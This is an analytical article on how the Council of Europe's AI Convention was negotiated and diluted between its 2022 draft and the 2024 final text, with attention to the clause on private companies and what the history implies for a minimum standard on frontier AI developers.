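# The Council of Europe AI Convention and how specific a negotiated floor for frontier AI developers could be

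## The treaty, its negotiators and how dilution can be measured

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (CETS 225, hereafter "the convention") is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Its full title continues with the words "and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law". The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, and nine states and the European Union signed it when it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Article 1 sets the aim of keeping activities throughout the life of an AI system "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law" (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention places duties on states, so a company that builds or sells AI systems has to act only when a state turns a duty into national law or some other measure.

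The treaty became more general as it was negotiated. The first draft, of June 2022, contained a list of banned AI practices and a rule that covered public bodies and private companies alike. The adopted text drops the list, states most duties as general principles, and lets each state choose how to address the risks of private companies' AI. "Dilution" here means that a rule in a later draft covers fewer actors, binds less firmly, is less exact, or has weaker oversight than in an earlier one. The term does not imply that the change was a mistake or that any particular state caused it. This history is relevant to how specific a minimum standard governments could agree on for the companies that train the most capable AI models.

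### The Council of Europe and its treaties

The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental organisation in Strasbourg, founded in 1949, with 46 member states. It is home to the European Convention on Human Rights and the court that applies it. The Council of Europe's *Do not get confused* page distinguishes it from the European Union, a separate organisation with which it is often confused. All 27 EU states are members, according to the Council of Europe's *Member States* page, and so are Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. Treaties are one of its main tools, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark puts their number at about 200.

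A new treaty starts with the Committee of Ministers, where the member governments sit, which approves the project and assigns the drafting to an expert committee. When a draft is ready, the ministers consult the Parliamentary Assembly, a body of 306 national parliamentarians. The Council of Europe's *Building a Europe for and with children* describes this step as a test of political reaction in the parliaments that will later debate ratification. The Council of Europe's treaty glossary explains that adoption then requires two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all representatives entitled to sit on the Committee of Ministers. Adoption makes the text final. No single government can veto it, but any government can decline to join the treaty afterwards, which gives drafters a reason to accommodate reluctant governments.

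A state joins the convention in stages. When it signs, it becomes a signatory: it endorses the text and signals that it means to go further, but in most cases the treaty does not yet bind it. It becomes a Party by ratifying, which is its formal consent to be bound. Ratification usually follows a vote in the national parliament and is complete when the state deposits a document with the Secretary General. The convention has no force until five states have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe members. Three more months must then pass, and it enters into force on the first day of the following month. States outside the Council of Europe can also become Parties. Those that helped write a treaty may be able to sign it directly, and the organisation's Treaty Office describes an invitation procedure, called accession, for the rest.

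Most of these treaties come with an explanatory report written by the drafting committee. The report can help a reader understand a clause, but the Council of Europe's *About Treaties* page states that such reports are not authoritative interpretations. The Explanatory Report to the AI convention (Council of Europe, 2024) includes the same disclaimer.

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the detail to national law or later instruments. The standard example is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which placed few specific obligations on states. Two years later, states added the Montreal Protocol, which set precise and elaborate rules. The AI convention's preamble likewise recognises the treaty's "framework character" and allows for further instruments on specific issues. The first two drafts had the word "Framework" in square brackets in their titles,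 which usually marks wording still to be settled, but the brackets were gone by July 2023.

### From CAHAI to the CAI

Preparation began in 2019. On 11 September, the Committee of Ministers asked an Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a legal framework was feasible and what it might contain, according to *The Council of Europe’s Feasibility Study on AI*. CAHAI adopted its feasibility study in December 2020 and its final paper at a plenary that ran from 30 November to 2 December 2021. The United States, Canada, Japan and Mexico were already taking part at this stage, according to *The Council of Europe’s recommendation for a legal framework on AI*.

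That final paper, the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), is the nearest thing to a blueprint. CAHAI recommended a binding "transversal" (cross-sector) treaty with "certain minimum standards" for public and private actors. It wanted the treaty to allow a full or partial ban on uses that pose an unacceptable risk, and singled out social scoring and some biometric systems for attention. It also wanted states to consider provisions on independent national supervisory authorities.

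Other parts of the paper favour a more general text. CAHAI did not think an international framework should contain "detailed technical parameters". It recommended drafting the text so that states outside Europe could easily join, partly to give industry a level playing field. Civil society groups had already warned that the recommendations fell short, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) recalled in *New Committee on Artificial Intelligence launches negotiations in the Council of Europe* (2022).

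The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over in January 2022 and held its first meeting on 4–6 April. In its terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), the ministers instructed it to run an international negotiation and prepare a legal framework "conducive to innovation" by 15 November 2023. The framework could consist of "a binding legal instrument of a transversal character, including notably general common principles", together with further binding or non-binding instruments for specific sectors.

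On 30 June 2022, in the wording that the Council of the EU reproduces, the ministers told the CAI to proceed "speedily" with a binding instrument "focused on general common principles" and open to non-member states. "Focused on" leaves less room for specific rules than "including notably" does. The chair's first draft, with its list of bans, has the same date. The Council of Europe's later *Terms of reference of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023) kept the original phrase, moved the deadline to 30 April 2024, and specified that the method for assessing AI risks would be legally non-binding. Article 6 of the convention also uses the phrase "general common principles".

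Some of the final text's generality was therefore already in what the ministers asked for. Comparing the final text with the June 2022 draft measures how far it moved from the chair's opening proposal, which was in places more specific than the ministers had required.

### The negotiators and the five texts

Each of the 46 member states had one vote in the CAI. The Explanatory Report names eleven states it calls non-European that took part as observers: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Argentina, Peru, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page also lists Cameroon, Ecuador and Ghana, which the Explanatory Report does not name among the negotiators. The European Commission negotiated for the European Union, and its delegation included staff from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and data protection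 supervisor. Another 68 representatives of civil society and industry had observer status.

Neither the observer states nor the EU could vote, but that is a poor guide to their influence. A treaty meant for the whole world loses much of its value if the United States or Japan stays out, and the EU's 27 member states held well over half of the votes.

The CAI held ten plenary meetings between April 2022 and March 2024. Five texts make it possible to follow the changes:

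- The June 2022 draft, dated 30 June, is the chair's first proposal, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2022). It was a restricted document. The civil liberties group Statewatch put it online, with comments from governments and others, in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.
- The January 2023 draft, dated 6 January, is the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023). The chair prepared it with the secretariat as a basis for the drafting.
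- The July 2023 draft, dated 7 July, followed the committee's first reading. It is the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023).
- The December 2023 draft, which the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December, gives the outcome of the second reading, with rival options side by side in square brackets.
- The final text emerged from the plenary of March 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, and the ministers adopted it that May.

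These texts differ in standing. The June 2022 and January 2023 drafts are the chair's work. In the July 2023 draft, an asterisk marks proposals by the chair that the committee had not yet discussed. Articles 1 to 16, which cover the scope, the general obligations and every principle, all have one. The provisions that states had provisionally agreed by then were mostly procedural or final clauses. In December 2023 every provision was still subject to reservations. So a clause that disappears between two drafts may be a proposal that failed, and its presence in the earlier draft is not evidence that states had accepted it.

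### Four dimensions of dilution

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes three properties that can be used to compare treaties. Obligation means that a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision means that the rule defines unambiguously what they must, may or must not do. Delegation means that third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and possibly make further rules. Each property is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. For instance, the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but gives almost no authority to any outside body.

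The dilution measures of bindingness, precision and outside checking correspond to these three properties. Coverage is an addition, because Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave the content of rules out of their definition, and which actors and activities a rule covers is part of its content. Measuring dilution without coverage would miss a lot, since a rule can stay binding, precise and subject to outside checking while half the actors are removed from its scope.

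The clauses below are invented. All of them concern one imaginary duty, the reporting of serious failures of AI systems.

| Dimension | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Each Party shall require all operators of AI systems, public and private, to report serious failures. | Each Party shall require public authorities that operate AI systems to report serious failures. |
| Bindingness | Each Party shall require operators to report serious failures. | Each Party shall, where appropriate, seek to encourage operators to report serious failures. |
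| Precision | Each Party shall require operators to report any failure that causes death or injury within 72 hours. | Each Party shall require operators to be adequately transparent about failures. |
| Outside checking | An independent committee shall inspect each Party's reporting system every two years and publish its findings. | The Parties shall exchange views on their reporting systems from time to time. |

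A weakly binding provision can still contain the word "shall". Abbott and colleagues place contingent duties, escape clauses and language that only urges states to act between an unconditional duty and an open denial of any legal intent. The 1990s climate convention belongs in this middle range because it requires states to limit greenhouse gases only after considering their own priorities and circumstances. Precision ranges from rules that leave only narrow questions of interpretation to wording so loose that nobody can tell whether a state has complied. Outside checking ranges from courts with binding powers, through monitoring and publicity, to a forum where governments talk.

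Vague law can work well where strong institutions apply it. The main American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and courts have built up the detail case by case. Few international bodies have such powers, and Abbott and colleagues point out that imprecise international rules are usually interpreted by the governments they are meant to govern. If a treaty gives up exact wording and has no outside body to supply the detail, comparing the wording alone would therefore understate how much has been lost.

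The four dimensions have limits as measures of dilution. A more precise rule is not necessarily stricter. Abbott and colleagues observe that "drive slowly" may slow traffic more than a limit of 55 miles per hour if people already drive at 50. The dimensions also have no common unit, so a gain on one does not cancel a loss on another. Clauses can also gain content between drafts. For example, the transparency article in the final text refers to identifying AI-generated content, but its counterpart in the July 2023 draft does not.

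Abbott and colleagues rate both the Vienna ozone convention and the Council of Europe's earlier framework convention on national minorities as high on obligation and low on precision and delegation. Low scores on those two properties are normal for a framework convention, so they show dilution only where an earlier draft scored higher.

### A floor for frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A floor is a minimum set of duties that every participating state agrees to impose on them, though each state may demand more. It might include testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release, protecting the trained model against theft, or telling a public authority about serious incidents. To work as a floor, it would need some strength on all four dimensions. If the duty is to test "adequately" and each state decides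 what that means, developers in two countries can face quite different requirements under the same wording, and the floor does not create the level playing field that CAHAI hoped for.

The convention is useful evidence because the negotiations over its binding rules for AI are finished, and enough drafts survive to compare what was proposed with what was kept. The participants included the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, along with the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the EU.

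The convention is a single case and an imperfect match for a floor on frontier AI developers. China, which has frontier developers of its own, took no part. The convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law across every kind of AI system, and the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report states that it is not intended to regulate AI technologies as such. A floor would cover a handful of companies and a narrower set of risks. That could make exact wording easier to agree on, or harder, because the costs would fall on a few firms that their home governments may want to protect.

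## How the negotiation was run and what each side asked for

The CAI's chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, wrote each draft with the Council of Europe's secretariat. Delegations sent comments, and the committee went through the text article by article (a "reading", in treaty practice) before the chair and secretariat wrote the next draft. Two readings led to the July and December 2023 drafts, and a third occupied the two plenaries of 2024.

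The committee aimed for consensus, so delegations could expect it to try to accommodate their objections, whether or not they had a vote. Observer states could propose wording and argue for it much as members did. Schneider opened the January 2023 plenary by asking everyone for "willingness to make compromises", according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023).

Who asked for what is harder to establish, because the committee's published lists of decisions mostly record procedure. Some evidence is in written comments that Statewatch put online. More comes from the news site Euractiv, which followed the talks closely and relied on leaked texts and anonymous sources. The fullest later account is Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a think tank. It draws on seven anonymous interviews from July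 and August 2025, with a government negotiator, two members of the CAI's Bureau (the small group that prepares its meetings), an AI expert, and one representative each of the European Commission, civil society and the private sector. The interviewees were recalling events more than a year old, and the Bureau members had helped run the process they described.

### The written comments of September 2022

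Digital Watch's *Council of Europe’s Committee on AI advances its work on international instrument* reports that the committee first exchanged views on the June 2022 draft that September. By then the secretariat had gathered written comments in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Seven member states (Andorra, Azerbaijan, Malta, Sweden, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom) and one observer state, Japan, contributed. The compilation has no submission from the United States, Canada, Israel or Norway.

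These comments are the best evidence of early positions because they are the governments' own words. Japan was the most critical. In half a page, it called the scope "unclear and too broad" and listed sixteen paragraphs, across seven articles, that seemed "too ambitious" and hard to implement. These included every paragraph on prohibited AI practices and four on national supervisory authorities. Japan did not ask for an exemption for private companies at this stage.

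Türkiye, by contrast, found the draft too general for a binding treaty and asked the CAI to bring back the more detailed work of CAHAI, the earlier preparatory committee, especially on risk levels and bans.

Switzerland took a middle position. It wanted the convention to build on existing international law, to regulate harmful effects instead of the technology itself, and to recognise that public and private actors have different responsibilities. It supported mechanisms to make the treaty effective, but wanted states to have as much leeway as possible in designing them. Switzerland also asked the committee to publish the draft, according to Statewatch.

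Sweden mainly asked questions. It wanted to know why the chair had chosen those particular practices for prohibition, and whether anyone had estimated the administrative burden of risk assessments. Malta agreed that states should regulate social scoring but thought a treaty on AI was the wrong place to do it, because social scoring is harmful whether or not AI is involved.

Statewatch describes the British comments as "initial official-level views", written while the country was between governments. Unlike several other delegations, the United Kingdom did not say that the treaty should cover the private sector, and it was concerned about unnecessary burdens on companies. Statewatch saw this as a sign of agreement with Washington, but the comments were provisional, so the omission is weak evidence of a settled British position.

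Statewatch also wrote, incorrectly, that the draft applied only to AI systems operated by the public sector. Article 4(1), which the International Commission of Jurists reproduced in its comments, covered AI activities "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors", so governments that wanted companies left out had to change the text. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), an observer in the committee, also told its members in *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the draft included the private sector, although states would very probably choose their own regulatory methods.

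In a long submission, Microsoft supported the broad direction of the draft, including the aim of narrowing the gap between public-sector and private-sector rules. It wanted the convention to set outcomes and let organisations decide how to reach them. It also asked for duties to be divided between the developers of a system and those who deploy it, and for "reasonable, effective, and appropriate" safeguards instead of the "all necessary" ones the draft required. Microsoft thought one article on public-sector AI was so broad that it might cover email services and spreadsheets.

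Civil society groups mostly wanted a wider and stricter text. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation, saw no sensible reason to limit two of the three proposed bans to public authorities, given how much power private companies have in AI.

### The European Union's late start

Malta and Sweden were the only EU states to comment in that round, probably because of a letter from the European Commission. Euractiv reported in October 2022, in a passage that Statewatch quotes, that the Commission had written to EU governments in August telling them to refrain from further engagement in the talks. The EU was still drafting its AI Act, a regulation that covers public and private AI systems across the Union, and risked agreeing to a treaty that conflicted with it.

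Hoxtell's interviews support this account. The Commission and civil society representatives said that Commission officials deliberately slowed the negotiations until the member states gave them a formal mandate. The Commission representative had little reason to invent this, because the delay irritated other delegations. The Council of the EU granted the mandate on 21 November 2022, warning in its decision that the convention "may affect existing and foreseeable future common Union rules or alter their scope". Negotiations began in earnest only in the spring of 2023.

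The civil society representative recalled that from then on the Commission held the 27 member states together by invoking the duty of sincere cooperation, the EU law principle that they must not undermine a common position.

The AI Act shaped what the Commission asked for. The Act applies to companies, so the Commission wanted the convention to apply to them too. The Commission representative said it had no mandate to include national security in the convention because EU governments had insisted on keeping it out of the Act. The Commission was also wary of going further than the Act unless that would strengthen human rights protection, though it supported safeguards for whistleblowers, as Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector* reports from Euractiv's coverage.

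### A drafting group closed to civil society and industry

The committee changed how it worked at its third plenary, on 11–13 January 2023. The Bureau had earlier asked for an agenda item on working methods, according to a Council of Europe report of the Bureau's meeting. The Council of Europe's agenda for the plenary includes that item and assigns the treaty's final provisions to a "Drafting Group", which only potential signatories could attend. Civil society and business observers could still speak in plenary and comment in writing, but they were no longer in the room when states negotiated the wording.

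Official papers confirm that the group existed. Euractiv's anonymous sources said that the United States was behind it and had asked for closed drafting so that countries' positions would not become public. According to passages Statewatch quotes, the committee never formally decided on the proposal, but the secretariat recorded it in the minutes as if it had. Euractiv's sources said the United States had pressured the secretariat, which wanted an American signature on the treaty.

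Hoxtell's interviews add other reasons for the exclusion and other supporters of it. A Bureau member said that positions had been leaking and complicating the talks, and governments argued that a states-only group would be faster and more candid. This is compatible with Euractiv's version, since a government worried about leaks also wants its position kept private. Citing the Commission and civil society representatives, Hoxtell reports that the Commission at first favoured open drafting but gave way after some EU states joined the United Kingdom and the United States in pushing for confidentiality. Statewatch's statement that the exclusion came "at the behest of the USA" may well be right about who proposed it, but it leaves out the European governments that agreed.

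The organisations objected at once. On 17 January, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), AlgorithmWatch, Global Partners Digital and Fair Trials issued a joint statement of concern, which appears in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). Civil society groups also wrote to the secretariat asking to observe the drafting sessions. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023) urged the committee to treat CAHAI's recommendations as the baseline for the text. In the United States, the office of Representative Sara Jacobs published a letter asking Secretary of State Antony Blinken to support an open and inclusive process.

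In February the committee published the January 2023 draft, as Switzerland had asked it to do with the previous draft. But the drafting group stayed closed, and its papers were classified. The ICC had planned to share the text with its members as it developed, according to its *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The private-sector representative told Hoxtell that the classification made it difficult for observers to gather their members' views. Global Partners Digital, an observer, stated in its *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023) that its comments relied solely on public documents.

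The committee divided its work between a drafting group and the plenary. In mid-2023 it finalised the first reading in the drafting group, according to the Council of Europe's list of decisions. In October it scheduled an online drafting meeting for 14 November and kept a second date in reserve. The December session had two days for the drafting group and two for the plenary, according to that meeting's list of decisions.

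Observers' written comments fed into the chair's proposals, and the government negotiator told Hoxtell that civil society had changed wording in the treaty and especially in its Explanatory Report. The civil society representative remembered short deadlines and having to repeat written points aloud in plenary to make sure delegations had noticed them. Hoxtell lists required risk and impact assessments among civil society's gains, but the chair's June 2022 draft already had an article on them, so the gain was keeping that duty in the text.

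### Whether the treaty should bind private companies

The hardest dispute was about private companies. At the plenary around the start of June 2023, the United States presented a written proposal, which Euractiv saw and quoted in *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* (2023). Under the proposal, the convention would automatically cover AI systems used "by or on behalf of the Party", meaning public bodies and their contractors. Beyond that, each state could "declare the extent to which this Convention shall apply within its jurisdiction".

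Negotiators called this the opt-in model. In the later stages, the Commission proposed an opt-out model instead, under which the convention would cover companies unless a state exempted them. Either model would let a government keep its companies out of the treaty. If the government did nothing, however, its companies would be covered under the opt-out but not under the opt-in. To exempt them from the opt-out, it would have to announce publicly that it was taking them out of a human rights treaty. Euractiv pointed out that the American opt-in model would spare governments that embarrassment.

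The government negotiator told Hoxtell that the American position came from domestic law. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and the Biden administration could direct federal agencies and set terms for their contractors but had little authority over other private uses. American negotiators therefore insisted that the United States could sign only with an opt-in. The constraint was real, but it also suited a government with most of the large AI companies on its territory.

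The United States wanted a narrower treaty in some respects. But according to the government negotiator and the civil society representative, it argued for including national security uses of AI. American officials reasoned that governments that abuse human rights, such as China's, would then have to accept limits on their security services to join. They also thought that democracies should not exempt themselves on security grounds. The EU asked for national security uses to be excluded.

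The evidence is less direct for the countries that supported the United States on companies. In June 2023 Euractiv named the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel without quoting a document or an official from any of them. Press reports from early 2024 add Japan, and Hoxtell's interviewees confirm Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. Only press reports name Israel. Some of these reports also describe the United Kingdom as an observer, but it is a member of the Council of Europe, so the American side included a country with a vote.

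Norway and Switzerland, both outside the EU, do not appear in either camp in these accounts. In 2022 Switzerland asked for public and private responsibilities to be treated separately, which would have been compatible with several outcomes.

Companies said little in the plenaries. The private-sector representative and two other interviewees told Hoxtell that businesses had realised early that the treaty would create no new direct obligations for them. American firms expected no new regulation from it, and firms operating in the EU would have to comply with the AI Act anyway. Companies' attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft came out.

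Trade associations were more active in Washington. In January 2024, the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), the Chamber of Progress and the Developers Alliance wrote to Blinken opposing any binding private-sector requirements. They warned of "discriminatory regulations targeting America's private sector" and argued that elected leaders at home should decide such rules (SIIA, 2024). They were responding to a letter from CAIDP, which wanted companies covered. The headline of SIIA's notice, *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts*, states the opposite of what the coalition requested.

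Civil society groups campaigned in several countries. An open letter in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve-outs* called on negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for security and defence. CADE's *Canadian civil society and experts rally against private sector carve-outs* reports that Canadian organisations and experts argued to their own government against an exemption for companies. Before the final session, Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch said that a treaty which did not reliably protect people from private companies' AI would be a "blank check for Big Tech".

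### The threat not to sign and the final bargain

Delegates clashed over the two models at the plenary of 23–26 January 2024. The Commission had opposed an automatic exemption for companies beforehand, arguing that this would weaken human rights protection and conflict with international law. According to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*, a summary of Euractiv's reporting, the Commission offered the opt-out to meet American concerns, but the plenary could not agree. The law firm Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies, but it names no source. The government negotiator later told Hoxtell that Washington would sign only with an opt-in, which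 supports Akin's report about the United States.

That threat gave a state without a vote a way to bargain. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI* says that the broadest possible acceptance was already an aim during the drafting. Without the United States, Canada and Japan, the treaty would have been largely European and would not have bound the government with jurisdiction over most of the biggest AI companies.

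An anonymous source told Euractiv that the Council of Europe hoped Washington would pay for outreach on the AI treaty, as it did for the organisation's cybercrime convention. The source said this might explain why the secretariat was lenient towards the American proposal. No document or named official supports the suggestion.

The EU could not easily have solved the problem by voting. If every Council of Europe member state voted, the 27 EU states would have needed at least four others to reach two thirds, and winning the vote would still not have made the United States sign.

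Several EU governments did not want that fight. Germany, France, Spain, Czechia, Estonia, Ireland and Hungary were willing to accept a narrower scope in return for wider uptake, according to CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty*. Hoxtell adds Romania, and cites press reports and a Bureau member for the general position. A concession would change little in these governments' own countries, because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU regardless of the treaty, but people in countries without such a law had the most to lose.

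The United States also had reasons to want a deal. Hoxtell's interviewees said the Biden administration saw the treaty as a way for democracies to agree on how governments should use AI, and as an instrument in its rivalry with China. A policy brief by GPPi (2026) calls the compromises on companies and national security "politically necessary to secure broad participation". They may have been, but nobody tested whether Washington would have refused an opt-out.

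The last plenary met on 11–14 March 2024. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* described the treaty that week as close to collapse, with Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom still backing the United States. There was also public dissent on the European side, where the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog and part of its delegation, criticised the proposed text in a statement for the meeting (EDPS, 2024). CADE quotes the statement as calling the draft a "missed opportunity to lay down a strong and effective legal framework".

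According to CADE's *Landmark agreement reached on Council of Europe’s AI treaty*, the committee reached agreement on 14 March. The result was close to the American model for companies, since each state chooses whether to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them or to address their risks by other measures. The Commission secured a condition that every state must declare its choice, according to Hoxtell. A government can therefore avoid applying the treaty's rules to its companies only if it declares that choice, whereas the 2023 American proposal would have let it do so by staying silent.

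Hoxtell also credits the EU's resistance with extending the convention to private contractors that work for public authorities. But the United States conceded little on this point, because its own proposal had covered AI used on behalf of the state nine months earlier.

The United States gave way on national security after concluding that the EU and other states could not change their positions. The convention exempts national security activities, with an added understanding that states will conduct them in line with international law. The civil society representative counted that wording as a success for the organisations that had opposed the exemption.

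## The clause on private companies

Article 3(1)(b) of the convention, the private-sector clause, is the compromise that ended the dispute over companies. The chair's first draft had no separate rule for companies.

### From one rule for everyone to three options

The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from June 2022, covered both public and private actors. It defined a "provider" as any person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, in order to put it into service, and a "user" as any person or body using one under its own authority. If a system posed significant risks, Article 12 required states to make its providers and users apply "all necessary preventive and mitigating measures" and keep records of the process.

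The text covered the public and private sectors equally, but Article 6 added requirements for the public sector alone, such as a legal basis for each use and a prior check that the use was necessary and proportionate.

The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated January 2023, kept the words that put private actors in scope. But a new first paragraph tied the scope to three situations: decisions by public authorities, effects on democratic institutions, and the provision of goods and services "in essential areas". The draft covered companies mainly through the third, whose long, open-ended list of areas included health, employment, finance and digital information. Even there, a state only had to ensure compatibility with existing law, insofar as that law already required private actors to respect human rights. Providers and users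 now had to apply "sufficient" measures instead of "all necessary" ones.

Coverage of companies had already narrowed a little by January 2023. The United States' written opt-in proposal cannot explain the chair's changes, because the United States presented it about five months after the chair made them.

Stoyanova's (2025) legal analysis of the treaty, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, describes both drafts as regulating private actors directly. This slightly overstates the case, since nearly every article placed its duty on the Parties. But the two drafts did require states to impose certain duties on providers and users, and the later texts mention neither group.

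The Council of Europe's July 2023 draft dropped the phrase about public and private actors, along with the definitions of provider and user. Article 4 covered the design, development, use and decommissioning of AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, without mentioning any actors. A clause like that would ordinarily cover anyone who carries out the activities, so it did not exclude companies. But their inclusion was less secure than under express wording, because a government that wanted companies left out no longer had to argue against the text.

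The chair may have left the actors out to keep the question open while delegations considered the American proposal, which was about a month old. No public document confirms this. When Stoyanova asked the CAI's secretariat about the negotiating papers, it replied in April 2025 that the preparatory works, including states' positions, were not publicly accessible.

By December 2023, the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contained three rival versions of the scope clause.

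| Option | Public authorities and bodies acting for them | Private companies |
|---|---|---|
| A | The convention applies. | The convention applies, because the clause names no actors. |
| B | The convention applies. | Each Party "undertakes to take appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention". |
| C | Each Party shall take "all appropriate measures, including legislation", to ensure that they meet the convention's requirements. | Each Party undertakes to "address progressively risks and impacts", in accordance with the convention's requirements. |

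Option A repeated the July wording almost unchanged. Option B took companies out of the main scope and gave states a separate, looser duty towards them. Option C kept everyone in scope, but a later chapter on implementation required states to ensure compliance by their own bodies and only to make progress on companies. Under all three, the convention itself was still the standard for the treatment of companies. None contained an opt-in, an opt-out or a declaration.

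According to *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024), the version that delegations received before the final plenary included opt-out clauses. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member of the Parliamentary Assembly, had attended several CAI plenaries on its behalf and wrote its report on the finished draft. She preferred option A but would have accepted one of the proposed opt-outs, which set strict conditions for exempting companies and still required any state using it to take steps to address private-sector risks. Instead, the closed drafting group introduced the present clause at the very end, and Ævarsdóttir reports that the plenary did not meaningfully discuss it.

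The final clause combines parts of the earlier proposals. The split between public authorities and everyone else follows option B, the words "address" and "risks and impacts" match option C, and the declaration resembles the American proposal of 2023. The clause drops the word "progressively", which had explicitly allowed states to move slowly. More importantly, states must address private-sector risks in a manner "conforming with the object and purpose" of the convention, rather than in accordance with its "requirements". It is much harder to show that a state has failed to conform with a purpose than that it has breached a requirement.

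### What the final clause requires

Article 3(1) of the adopted text (Council of Europe, 2024, Treaty Series No. 225) has two subparagraphs. Subparagraph (a) requires each Party to apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors acting on their behalf. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, this requirement covers companies working under contract to a public authority and extends to public procurement.

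Stoyanova connects subparagraph (a) to the general international rules on state responsibility. Under those rules, a private body's acts count as the state's own if the law gives the body governmental powers or if the state directs or controls those acts. The treaty, the Explanatory Report and the general rules use different terms, so the boundary is not sharp. Subparagraph (a) clearly covers a company that decides benefit claims for a ministry, but it is harder to say whether it covers one that sells the ministry an ordinary writing assistant.

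Subparagraph (b) covers all other private activity and first requires each Party to "address risks and impacts" arising from it. "Address" is vague, but paragraph 29 of the Explanatory Report says that acknowledging a risk is not enough and that a Party must adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures. The duty does not necessarily require new legislation, and the same paragraph accepts "administrative and voluntary measures". Paragraph 17 adds that measures predating the treaty may be as sufficient as new ones. A government could therefore rely on its existing consumer and equality laws together with an industry code, provided that these really deal with the risks.

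Each Party chooses how to carry out the duty. It can apply "the principles and obligations set forth in Chapters II to VI" to private actors, or take "other appropriate measures to fulfil the obligation". Chapters II to VI contain the treaty's general obligations, its principles, and its provisions on remedies, risk management and implementation.

The last four words of that phrase tie the alternative measures to the duty at the start of the subparagraph, so states must act on private companies' AI and can choose only how. *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*, a commentary on the draft, wrongly describes the inclusion of the private sector as a matter for each state. A Party that did nothing about companies would breach the treaty, whatever its declaration contained.

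Stoyanova concludes that the difference between the two routes is hard to pin down. Stoyanova suggests that applying the chapters could mean passing national laws that impose requirements on companies in the treaty's own terms, such as human dignity and reliability. The other route seems to leave states more discretion. But Article 1(2) allows a Party to give effect to any provision through "legislative, administrative or other measures", and paragraph 20 of the Explanatory Report includes guidance, circulars and industry agreements on self-regulation among these. A state that applies the chapters can therefore use these tools too.

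The two options still differ in what a state has to cover. A Party that applies the chapters needs some measure on every subject in them, including transparency, accountability and remedies, so an outside reader can check that list for gaps. If a Party takes other measures instead, the reader has no such list and can only ask whether those measures serve the treaty's broad purpose.

A state states its choice in a declaration to the Secretary General when it signs or when it deposits its ratification, and the Secretary General immediately passes the declaration on to the other Parties. The declaration must specify how the state "intends to implement this obligation", but picking one of the two routes seems to be enough under the wording of the clause. Nothing expressly requires the state to name a law, a regulator or a deadline.

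The clause also sets no default for a state that ratifies without declaring anything. That state would break the rule on declarations and would still have to address private-sector risks, but the chapters would not automatically apply to its companies, although they would have under an opt-out.

Parties may amend their declarations "at any time and in the same manner", with no notice period and no need for other states to agree. One government could bring companies under the chapters and its successor could take them out again without leaving the treaty. According to paragraph 30 of the Explanatory Report, the drafters expect Parties that have not applied the chapters to companies to develop their approach over time. This is close to option C's "progressively", but it is an expectation in a non-binding commentary and does not oblige Parties to change their approach.

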